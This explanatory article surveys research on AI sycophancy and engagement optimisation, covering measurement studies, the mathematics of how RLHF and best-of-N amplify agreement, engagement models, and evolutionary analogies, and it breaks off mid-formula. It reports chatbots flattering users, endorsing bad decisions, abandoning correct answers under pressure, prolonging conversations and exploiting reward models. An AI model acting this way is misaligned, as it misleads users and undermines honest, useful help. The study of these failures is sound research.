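# Sycophancy and engagement optimisation in AI systems

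## What sycophancy and engagement optimisation mean

In AI research, sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to fit its answer to what the user believes or wants to hear, at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a park visitor who found no bins, hung some bags of rubbish on a tree branch, and asked an internet forum whether this was wrong. The human answer was yes, because people are expected to take their rubbish home from a park without bins, and bins attract vermin. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, gave the opposite verdict. It told the visitor, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable," and said it was regrettable that the park had provided no bins.

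Engagement is how much people use a product, which a company might measure by clicks, conversation length or return visits. Engagement optimisation is the developer's practice of training, selecting or ranking a system's outputs to raise such a measure, whereas sycophancy is a behaviour of the model itself. The two are related because people often like agreement and praise, so a system that developers tune to what people like may give more of both than the facts justify.

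### Forms of sycophancy

Most research on sycophancy concerns models agreeing with a user's false belief, such as that Nice is the capital of France. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 covered models openly giving in to the user on a checkable claim. Only 11 looked at the less obvious case, where the model answers a question without correcting its mistaken premise.

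A model can also change a correct answer when the user writes "Are you sure?" without offering any argument. Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours, and the researchers rated this one as the most clearly sycophantic.

The rubbish in the park illustrates a third form, endorsing a bad decision. Such decisions can't be checked against a fact, so Cheng and colleagues compared the models' responses with the forum's verdicts. Across posts where the forum had blamed the poster, eight models from 2024 and early 2025 took the poster's side 42% of the time on average. The forum's verdicts are a rough guide to right and wrong, so this figure measures how often the models disagreed with the forum. Cheng and colleagues describe the behaviour as excessive preservation of "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's word for the self-image that a person tries to maintain around others.

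Unearned praise is harder to define, because the same compliment can be fair to one person and absurd to another. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) scores the praise in a response, $P$, estimates the praise that the situation warrants, $W$, and measures the excess as $\max(0, P - W)$. More praise is warranted the further a user's contribution exceeds what one would expect from that user. Hearty congratulations are therefore fine for a five-year-old who does a simple sum, but "Great work!" is too much for an engineer who does similar arithmetic. By this measure, GPT-5.4 overpraised in 15.1% of its responses and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 12.0%. The rates were much higher on moral reasoning, at 53.9% and 41.9% respectively, while Sonnet's rate on chemistry questions was only 0.3%.

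These forms can occur separately. A model can contradict a user and flatter them in the same paragraph, and *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) argues that agreement and praise are distinct behaviours.

### What sycophancy is not

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a response counts as sycophantic when it meets three conditions. The user gives a cue, such as an opinion, a leading question or a claim to expertise; the response shifts towards that cue; and the shift makes the answer worse, for example by leaving an error uncorrected or a doubtful premise unexamined. Courtesy, warmth and adapting tone to a nervous beginner don't count, because they leave the substance of the answer unchanged. Changing an answer in response to a good argument doesn't count either, because the answer is no worse for it. The third condition is the most important,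 but applying it takes judgement, and Li and colleagues have so far tried the rule on only 48 items.

A model may also agree with a falsehood because it would have given the wrong answer anyway, which is error rather than sycophancy. The standard precaution is to first ask each question without a user's opinion, then test for sycophancy only on the questions the model answers correctly.

A user's opinion is itself a kind of evidence, so it can be hard to tell sycophancy from a reasonable change of mind. *BASIL* (2025) criticises tests that only count changed answers, because some of the changes may be rational. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models answer correctly, added a claim supporting a wrong option, and varied who made the claim. The user's claim influenced the models more than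 a neutral third party's did, but a claim from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, influenced them far more than the user's. It made little difference whether the models were told that the user or only a private grader would read the answer. Much of what looks like approval-seeking may therefore be excessive trust in whatever the prompt contains.

That would significantly change the usual account, at least for factual questions. But it would describe how the models behave now without explaining how they came to behave that way. Training on approval could have taught them to go along with claims in general, a habit that would persist even without an audience.

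In the same experiments, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a credible source made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%. A lower rate is not necessarily better, because in half of the test questions the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. Some of the apparent resistance to sycophancy was therefore a failure to accept correct suggestions.

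### How a chatbot learns from people

Developers first pretrain a neural network, adjusting it until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can imitate most kinds of writing, including flattery and blunt correction, but has no consistent tendency to be useful.

To give it one, developers collect preference data. People see two or more answers to the same prompt and choose the one they think better. Nobody has to spell out what "better" means, which is very convenient and also the weak point, since a rater who cannot check a claim may go by its tone, or by whether it matches what they already thought. (An audit by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues in 2023 found that raters do sometimes choose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.)

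Human choices are slow and expensive, so developers train a reward model to predict them. It gives each answer a score, and in the common Bradley–Terry version the scores translate into a predicted choice:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. When the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. It predicts that 73% of people will choose the higher-scoring answer when the lead is one point, and 88% when it is two. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. It does not take into account whether people chose an answer because it was accurate or because it was comforting.

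The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the chatbot from moving too far from the model as it was before this stage. The weaker the penalty, the greater the optimisation pressure. Developers can also apply pressure without changing the chatbot, by having it generate N answers and keeping the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-N. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) argues that the bias towards sycophancy comes from the learned scores, and hence from the human choices behind them, and that optimisation can amplify it but does not create it.

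Learning from people can continue after release. Users give feedback deliberately, by clicking a thumbs-up or a heart, and unintentionally, by sending another message or coming back the next day. A company can use these signals in further training, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. It can also run an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions of a product, and keep the version that does better. This selection can favour a pleasing model even if nobody trained it to please.

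In the survey of specialists by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% agreed that RLHF or preference learning is the primary cause of sycophancy. The training experiments are better evidence than specialists' opinions.

### Correctness, approval and continued use

A developer might want an answer to be correct, to win the user's approval in the moment, or to keep them using the product. Discussions of sycophancy and engagement optimisation often conflate these three aims. They usually go together, since people tend to like good answers and come back for more, which makes approval and use tempting proxies for quality.

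When the truth is unwelcome, the answer that wins approval differs from the correct one. If a user asks a chatbot to confirm a household budget total that is wrong, "Looks right to me" may earn a thumbs-up that a correction would not, because the user doesn't yet know about the error. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in personal quarrels. Participants rated the sycophantic model's responses as higher in quality, but those responses left them more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends.

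A less correct answer can lead to more use even when it doesn't flatter the user. For example, if someone asks how to reset a router, a complete answer ends the conversation after one message, while an answer that omits a step brings the user back twice. The incomplete answer therefore scores higher if answers are measured by conversation length.

The difference between approval and continued use gets less attention. A compliment may win approval today and become tiresome by the end of the month. A chatbot that ends every reply with a teaser may irritate people and still get another message out of them. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence that different ways of pleasing users affect continued use differently. Participants read conversations between a person and a chatbot, then rated the chatbot. The more fawning it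 seemed, the less they trusted it and the less they wanted to use it. Apparent excitement about the conversation had the opposite association, and uncritical agreement had almost no relation to intended use. These are correlations, and like the quarrel study's results, they reflect what people said they would do rather than what they did.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of something people want but find hard to measure. Thumbs-up ratings and return visits are both proxies for good answers. A reward model's score is a less direct proxy because it predicts approval, which itself only suggests quality.

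Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. This happens because a proxy matches its goal in ordinary cases, but optimising for the proxy favours cases where the two differ.

In a hypothetical example, a user holds a false belief and the starting model gives three kinds of answer. Half are muddled, and the reward model scores them 3. Another 40% are clear corrections, which score 8. The remaining 10% clearly agree with the user and score 9, because raters slightly favoured agreement. Best-of-N then gives the following results.

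| Answers drawn (N) | Clear corrections | Clear agreement | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 5.6 |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 7.6 |
| 8 | 43% | 57% | 8.6 |
| 16 | 19% | 81% | 8.8 |

A little optimisation pressure helps because it removes muddled answers. More pressure replaces good corrections with agreement. The score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement. If corrections had scored 9 and agreement 8, the same pressure would have removed agreement instead. Goodhart's law therefore does not make sycophancy inevitable, because the outcome depends on which kind of answer scores highest.

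### The dispute over measurement

"Sycophancy" suggests an effort to win somebody's favour, but *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on it rarely involves people. The paper sorts existing tests into five kinds. A tester may give the model an invented user profile, ask "Are you sure?", plant misleading keywords, pair an image with a false description, or have a second language model judge the answers. None of the studies reviewed measured how people perceive the supposedly sycophantic responses. One employed crowdworkers, but only to rate the model's overall performance.

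Each kind of test also has its own defects. A model that adapts its answer to an invented profile may be personalising it properly, and a model that changes its answer when asked "Are you sure?" may just be unstable. Batzner and colleagues prefer a plainer term, such as "agreeableness bias", where human perception is not involved.

This objection matters most for the causal claim that models are sycophantic because people reward it, since testing that claim requires finding out what people reward. It matters less if sycophancy means fitting an answer to the user at the cost of accuracy, because a test can detect that without human observers, and flattery that users don't notice may well be the more harmful kind.

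The studies in the review date from 2024 or earlier, and newer studies have begun to collect human judgements. Rehani and colleagues built their scale on ratings from 877 people. In the two studies that compared a chatbot told to flatter with one told to challenge, the 586 participants readily told them apart. Subtler cases are harder to judge. Two veteran schoolteachers who looked for excessive praise in responses that Vennemeyer and colleagues had collected agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

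Experts do not agree on the boundaries either. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 94.3% of respondents called sycophancy a significant problem, but their ratings of specific behaviours varied widely. Nearly all counted open flattery as sycophancy, while softened feedback and a deferential tone received close to neutral ratings. Some experiments use an even looser definition. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) counts any active affirmation of a user's views, whether or not those views are mistaken.

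Differences like these can reverse a ranking. SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while the advice-based benchmark from Cheng and colleagues ranked Gemini as the least. Both results can be right, since a model that resists agreeing with users when giving advice may still give in when they challenge its arithmetic. A percentage for "sycophancy" is therefore of little use unless readers know which behaviour the test counted and what it treated as the proper answer. A study without human participants also cannot show that anyone would have preferred the sycophantic reply.

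## The mathematics of training on approval

If raters even slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, training on their choices can produce a much larger change in the chatbot's behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues derive the size and direction of that change from the starting model's answers and the reward model's scores. They assume that training finds the exact optimum, which real training only approximates, because this makes the formulas simple enough to check on a pocket calculator.

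### How training reweights answers

Take a single prompt in which the user states a false belief. The starting model gives each possible answer $y$ with some probability $\pi_0(y)$, and the reward model gives that answer a score $r(y)$. RLHF looks for new probabilities $\pi$ that make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\text{average score under } \pi \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

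The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure. The optimum has a simple form:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

Idealised training multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by a weight, $e^{\beta r(y)}$. It then divides by $Z$, the average weight across the starting model's answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. An answer that the starting model never gives therefore keeps a probability of zero. Adding the same number to every score makes no difference, because it cancels out in the division.

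Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers agree with the false belief and score 1.0, and the other 70% correct it and score 0.5.

| Pressure (β) | Weight on agreeing answers | Weight on corrections | Average weight (Z) | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 30% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 54% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 7.4 | 21.6 | 76% |

Agreement starts out as the less common response and scores only half a point higher, but at β = 4 it makes up three quarters of the answers.

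Shapira and colleagues express the change as a covariance. Let $A$ be 1 when an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 when it corrects it. Then

$$\text{new rate of agreement} - \text{old rate} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

with the covariance taken over the starting model's answers. It is positive when agreeing answers tend to carry above-average weights. The proof takes only a few lines: the new rate is the average of $A$ times the weight, divided by the average weight, and subtracting the old rate leaves the definition of a covariance over $Z$.

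Because $A$ is either 0 or 1, the covariance equals $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$, where $p$ is the starting rate of agreement, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. In the example at β = 2, the covariance is 0.21 × (7.39 − 2.72), or about 0.98. Dividing by the average weight of all answers, 4.12, gives 0.24, the rise from 30% to 54%.

Nothing in the proof depends on agreement or on human raters. If $r$ were a prediction of how long the user will keep talking, and $A$ marked answers that end with a teaser, the same formula would give the change in teasers. (It has the same form as the Price equation in evolutionary biology.)

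### What decides the direction

At low pressure, the weight $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change in agreement is approximately

$$\beta \; p(1-p) \times \text{reward gap}$$

The reward gap is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of corrections. At low pressure, agreement rises if the gap is positive and falls if it is negative. In the example, a β of 0.1 raises agreement by about one percentage point.

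At higher pressure, average scores can mislead because exponential weights favour the very highest scores. Suppose that agreeing answers always score 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 10% are superb and score 3. Corrections average only 0.3, so at β = 0.5 agreement rises from 30% to 34%. But at β = 2 the superb corrections dominate, and agreement falls to 7%. Conversely, a few sycophantic answers with extremely high scores could dominate even though the average sycophantic answer scores badly. A developer who checks only average scores could therefore be wrong about whether training will increase or reduce sycophancy.

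The factor $p(1-p)$ explains why training barely changes a model that starts out almost always giving the same answer. It is 0.21 when 30% of answers agree with the user but about 0.01 when 1% do. With the scores from the worked example, a β of 2 raises agreement from 1% to only 2.7%. At moderate pressure, Shapira and colleagues are right that confidence independent of the user's stance effectively eliminates the amplification. Stronger pressure can still make a rare answer common, because training multiplies the small probability it already has. At β = 10, the same scores would raise agreement from 1% to 60%.

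The relevant $p$ is the rate of agreement after the user has offered an opinion. A model may answer a plain question correctly 99% of the time and still answer less consistently when the question comes with the user's opinion.

### Best-of-N

Selecting among finished answers follows a similar rule. Let $U$ be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. That answer wins a best-of-N contest if the other N − 1 answers all score lower, which happens with probability $U^{N-1}$. Leaving ties aside, the change in agreement is exactly

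$$N \; \mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

with no approximation about training, because there is none.

Unlike RLHF, best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, not their size. In the worked example, best-of-four selects an agreeing answer unless all four answers are corrections, so the agreement rate is $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%. The rate would still be 76% if agreeing answers scored 0.51 instead of 1.0, but RLHF at β = 4 would turn that small lead into a rise of less than one percentage point. A reward model with a slight but consistent bias may therefore do little harm in training and a lot of harm in selection.

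### Where the reward gap comes from

The reward gap comes from people's choices. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people will choose one over the other, so the half-point gap in the worked example corresponds to raters choosing agreement over correction 62% of the time. With enough optimisation pressure, training on that preference produces a chatbot that agrees 76% of the time.

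Whether a reward model favours agreement depends on how raters choose between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, can't by themselves raise one group's scores relative to the other's. For each mixed pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average these across pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly and the reward model has learned their preferences perfectly, this average equals the average reward for agreeing answers minus the average for correcting ones.

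The resulting bias need not favour any side of a debate. Raters may prefer agreement both when users are sceptical of climate change and when they exaggerate its effects. Balancing the opinions in the prompts is therefore not enough to remove the bias.

The gap can still be negative when raters choose agreement in most comparisons, because log-odds give great weight to answers that almost always lose. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are tactful, and raters choose these over a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% are fawning, and raters choose them only 1% of the time. Overall, raters choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. But the tactful answers score 0.41 above corrections and the fawning ones score 4.60 below, which averages to a gap of −0.09.

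Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any majority in favour of agreement short of unanimity. But they quickly become far-fetched. If raters chose the tactful answers 80% of the time, they would have to choose the fawning ones less than once in 260,000 comparisons for the gap to turn negative.

The negative gap would not keep agreement down for long, because as pressure increases, training removes the fawning answers and keeps the tactful ones. Agreement starts at 30%, dips very slightly, rises back above 30% once β passes about 0.1, and reaches 37% at β = 1. In this example, the raters' majority predicts the outcome better than the reward gap does, except at very low pressure.

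Raters' choices can also be too inconsistent for any set of scores to fit. In a case the paper constructs, raters choose an agreeing answer over one correction 98% of the time, that correction over a second one 94% of the time, and the second correction over the agreeing answer 64% of the time. These preferences form a circle, which no scores can reproduce. The best-fitting scores give a gap of −0.07, although the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32. Shapira and colleagues show that the gap must be positive if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the reward model's errors, so this problem mainly affects close calls.

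### Rating replies to one's own prompts

Raters might choose an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's belief. A rater who thinks that muscle turns into fat will probably prefer the answer that confirms it.

Based on this second explanation, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models, and the chatbots trained on them, will be more sycophantic if the people who write the prompts also rate the replies. The writer is certain to hold any misconception they express in the prompt, while an independent rater may not share it. If they are right, thumbs-up buttons are a riskier source of training data than hired raters, because the person clicking is nearly always the person who wrote the prompt.

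The paper does not test this, but *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence by comparing three sets of human choices. For mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, it subtracts the share of pairs in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on competing answers. It was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, where Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the requests, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which sampled raters across five countries to capture diverse values.

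The conjecture would predict roughly this ordering. Across all claims, though, the preference for agreeable answers was slightly stronger in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena. The datasets also differ in prompts, instructions and the models that wrote the answers. A proper test would have the writer of each prompt and a stranger rate the same pair of answers.

### Testing the predictions

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added pressure from a user, who either suggested an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. Three open reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters,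 then scored all 128 answers.

The reward gap was positive on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so the reward models favoured correction on most of them. Challenges produced a positive gap slightly more often than suggestions did, and the largest reward model was no better than the smallest. Training could still raise sycophancy overall, because the size of each gap matters as well as its sign. For example, if 35 prompts in 100 had a gap of +1.0 and the other 65 had −0.4, agreement would rise on average at low pressure, provided the starting model was equally undecided on all of them.

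The 30–40% figure is also less exact than it looks. The two instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. If the style did change, a reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would appear to favour agreement. Some prompts also contained no false belief, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

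Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided much of the style problem by changing only what the user said and leaving the candidate answers alone. They tested five reward models and kept only the questions on which each model ranked the correct answer first when the user made no suggestion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the models endorsed it in 24% to 63% of cases. The model that led a standard leaderboard did so in 31%. Newer models generally endorsed wrong answers less often than the oldest one.

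In a second experiment, Shapira and colleagues tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They split the prompts by whether the gap was positive or negative, then ran best-of-N on a different model's answers to the same prompts. As N grew, agreement with the user's mistake rose in the positive group and fell in the negative group, as the theory predicts.

The result follows partly from the method, since the reward model that measured the gap also picked the winning answers. But it wasn't guaranteed, because the researchers had measured the gap on answers written to order, and it also had to hold for answers that another model gave without being told to agree or correct, which it did. They also compared a model based on Llama 3 before and after reinforcement learning, and found more sycophancy afterwards. This comparison covers only one pair of models, so it illustrates the theory but doesn't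 show how common the effect is.

### When users' behaviour misrepresents what they want

In the theory so far, the trouble starts when a rater prefers the wrong answer. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a different problem, in which users do things they would rather not do. In its example, a party host sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, but the guest may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

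Their model concerns a feed of posts or videos, and it splits the user in two. The impulsive side responds only to the item in front of it. The considered side thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. Four quantities determine what happens:

- $v$ is the average value of an item to the considered side while its interest lasts.
- $W$ is what the user could have gained by doing something else in the time that an item takes.
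- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that the considered side is still interested.
- $p$ is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side, so that the user goes straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. While the considered side is interested, the user gets through $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $v - W$ from each. Once that interest has gone, the impulsive side keeps the user there for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each of these wastes $W$. Adding the phases together gives the average session length $T$ and the user's average net benefit $S$:

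$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If $S$ would be negative, the considered side doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero. With $v = 3$ and $W = 1$, the formulas give these results.

| Moreishness (p) | Continued interest (q) | Session length (T) | Benefit to user (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 items | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 items | 3 |
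| 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 items | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 items | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.5 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 items | 10 |

A five-item session can be worth 1 or 10 to the user, and the company can't tell which from session length alone. If the company makes its content steadily more moreish, every A/B test shows an improvement until the user abruptly leaves. In this example, the content that produces the longest sessions gives the user no net benefit.

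Kleinberg and colleagues assume a company that wants only to make its users happy. The harm comes from treating behaviour as a reliable guide to what people want, so better intentions alone would not prevent it. More data of the same kind would not help either, although other kinds might. For instance, if sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, moreishness is a likely cause.

They also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising the user's benefit when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. The two aims conflict only when the most engaging content is more moreish than the best content, or when it holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Router instructions with a missing step lengthen a conversation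 in much the same way, without being moreish.

The model needs some adjustment to apply to conversation, because a chatbot responds to each user as it goes. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, lets the algorithm adapt in this way and examines when users can train it to serve them better. One example is a therapy chatbot that prolongs conversations with emotional validation, even when this delays progress. In Shirali's model, the user's considered side decides whether to engage, and the impulsive side determines for how long.

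Users can therefore steer the algorithm only by refusing. Suppose a user stays for ten minutes when given validation and four when given more useful advice. The algorithm gets more of the user's time from advice only if the user turns down validation more than 60% of the time, and the user loses any benefit from each conversation they refuse. Shirali proves that refusing is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. The others end up adapting to the algorithm. A mildly inconvenient signal, such as an extra click to express disapproval, can make steering much easier.

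These models show that a well-meaning company can harm its users by maximising engagement, but not how often this happens. That depends on how moreish real products are, which neither paper measures.

### What the idealised models leave out

Shapira and colleagues assume that the reward model learns from unlimited comparisons and that training reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models learn from limited data and must extrapolate to answers unlike any that people rated. Strong optimisation pressure tends to exploit their errors. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses how selecting answers with an imperfect reward affects their true quality. As selection pressure increases, quality may rise steadily, fall steadily, or change direction at some point. The covariance formula can't determine which will happen, because it describes how often a behaviour occurs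 under a given set of scores, and those scores may be wrong.

The theory also treats every prompt separately. A real chatbot uses the same network for all prompts, so what it learns on one affects its answers to others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when most users' claims are true, raters may have good reason to reward agreement, but this can still teach the model a general link between agreement and reward. The model might then be sycophantic on prompts with false beliefs even if the gap on those prompts is zero or negative.

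Raters' preferences are also a fixed input, although their working conditions may change what they choose. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that conditions shared by a group of raters can bias them all in the same direction. Developers often check quality by seeing whether raters agree with one another, but this would miss a shared bias.

Sycophancy can arise without human preferences for agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that models can learn it from neutral preference data, depending on which model generated the data and which training objective the developer used. Context can also increase sycophancy without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage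 points across 14 models.

The engagement model is also simplified. It assumes that users can accurately estimate how much they will benefit from a visit, that content has the same average properties throughout a session, and that users never form habits. Kleinberg and colleagues note that habit formation may play a major part in overuse, in which case the abrupt departure in their model might come much later or not at all.

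## The comparison with natural selection

Training on approval makes some answers more common at the expense of others, much as natural selection does with inherited traits. Selection keeps whatever gets copied, whether or not it is true or good for its carrier. One example is the t haplotype, a stretch of chromosome in house mice. A male with one copy passes it to around 90% of his offspring instead of the usual half, because it impairs the sperm that lack it. Males with two copies die before birth or are sterile, yet the haplotype persists.

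An agreeable falsehood could succeed for a similar reason. If training reinforces answers based only on user approval, accuracy helps an answer only when users notice and like it. This comparison is mathematically exact but limited in scope. Some writers also argue that the characters chatbots play are themselves evolving, like parasites, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

### The Price equation

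George Price, a chemist who turned to population genetics, published the relevant formula in *Selection and Covariance* (1970). Let $z$ be an individual's value for some trait, and let $w$ be its fitness, meaning the number of offspring it leaves. If offspring exactly resemble their parents, the average of the trait changes in one generation by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

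where $\bar{w}$ is the average fitness. Suppose 30% of a population has a trait and leaves three offspring each, while the rest leave one. The covariance is 0.21 × 2, or 0.42, and the average fitness is 1.6. The trait therefore gains 26 percentage points and reaches 56%.

To apply this to AI training, answers replace individuals, and the weight $e^{\beta r}$ that idealised training gives an answer with score $r$ replaces the number of offspring. The average weight $Z$ replaces $\bar{w}$, and the result is the covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues. The optimisation pressure $\beta$ then behaves like a number of generations. If an answer leaves $e^{r}$ copies per generation, its weight after four generations is $e^{4r}$, the same as in training with β = 4. In the earlier example, where agreement scored 1.0 and correction 0.5, agreement would rise over four generations from 30% to 41%,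 54%, 66% and 76%.

Best-of-N sampling also fits the comparison with natural selection. An answer's fitness is $N U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the share of answers that score no higher. This fitness depends on the answer's rivals, as an animal's would when competing for a single nest site.

The Price equation is an accounting identity that holds for any collection in which some items leave more copies than others, such as a library that orders extra copies of popular novels. The fact that it also applies to AI training therefore can't show that training resembles evolution in any further respect, such as producing arms races or parasites.

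The full equation also has a second term, for the ways in which offspring differ from their parents:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $\Delta z$ is the difference between a parent's trait and the average among its offspring. It is zero in idealised training, which copies answers perfectly, but it can matter a lot when people pass text from one chatbot to another. Suppose 10% of these texts mention spirals and people copy all texts equally often, but the chatbot rewriting them adds spirals to 30% of those that had none. After one round, 37% of the texts mention spirals, without any selection. A theme can therefore spread because models keep adding it, even when people are no more likely to copy texts that contain it.

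### Supernormal stimuli

A herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill to get food. Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported in 1950 that chicks pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Biologists call the rod a supernormal stimulus, meaning an artificial object that triggers a response more strongly than the natural one does.

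The consequences can be worse than a few wasted pecks. In *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The males' rule of thumb for recognising females had worked well enough before there were bottles, but these were brown and shiny with small bumps near the base, rather like a very large female. The beetles stayed on the bottles until the researchers pulled them off, and ants were biting one of them.

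People's habits for judging advice likewise developed among other people, who get bored, disagree and give compliments sparingly. A chatbot can offer more interest and praise than any friend would. If these act as supernormal stimuli, users' approval should keep rising as developers increase them beyond what people normally offer. Developers need not intend this effect, just as brewers did not intend to attract beetles. Reward models may respond to extreme answers in the same way.

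The evidence so far is mixed. In the study by Rehani and colleagues, people trusted fawning chatbots less, so flattery is not simply a supernormal stimulus for humans, as the red rod is for gull chicks. A chatbot's apparent excitement about the conversation is a better candidate, because it was associated with greater interest in using the chatbot. A proper test would increase one such feature in small steps and find where approval peaks.

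### Signals that influence their receivers

Many animal signals, unlike the beer bottles that fool beetles, evolved to affect whoever receives them. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in *Animal Signals: Information or Manipulation?* (1978) that selection favours signals for their effect on the receiver's behaviour, whether or not they inform the receiver. Male fireflies, for example, flash in a pattern particular to their species, and females of the same species flash back. James Lloyd reported in 1975 that predatory *Photuris* females answer males of several other species, adjusting their reply to each species, and eat the males that come close.

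The males keep responding because most replies still come from real mates. Manipulation is limited because selection favours receivers who ignore a signal if it misleads too often. Krebs and Dawkins added in 1984 that signals should become loud and repetitive where receivers resist them, but quiet where both sides gain from communicating, and that these quiet signals should take little effort to produce.

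For chatbots, this predicts that praise will inflate and users will discount it. It also predicts more honest answers where users can easily check them, for example by running a piece of code. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely overpraised on chemistry but often did on moral reasoning, which is at least consistent with the second prediction. But chemistry questions also give less occasion for praise, whether or not users can check the answers.

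The analogy fits the signaller poorly. A *Photuris* female gets a meal, whereas a chatbot gets nothing it needs. The company may benefit from a pleased customer, but approval training could produce flattery even if it lost the company money. The timing also differs, since a user can become wary of compliments within weeks, but that wariness affects the model only if it shows up in new training data.

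### Parasites and how they travel

A parasite that kills its host quickly may lose its chance to spread. Roy Anderson and Robert May gave this idea a standard form in *Coevolution of Hosts and Parasites* (1982). The number of new infections that one infected host causes is roughly

$$R_0 = \frac{b N}{d + v + c}$$

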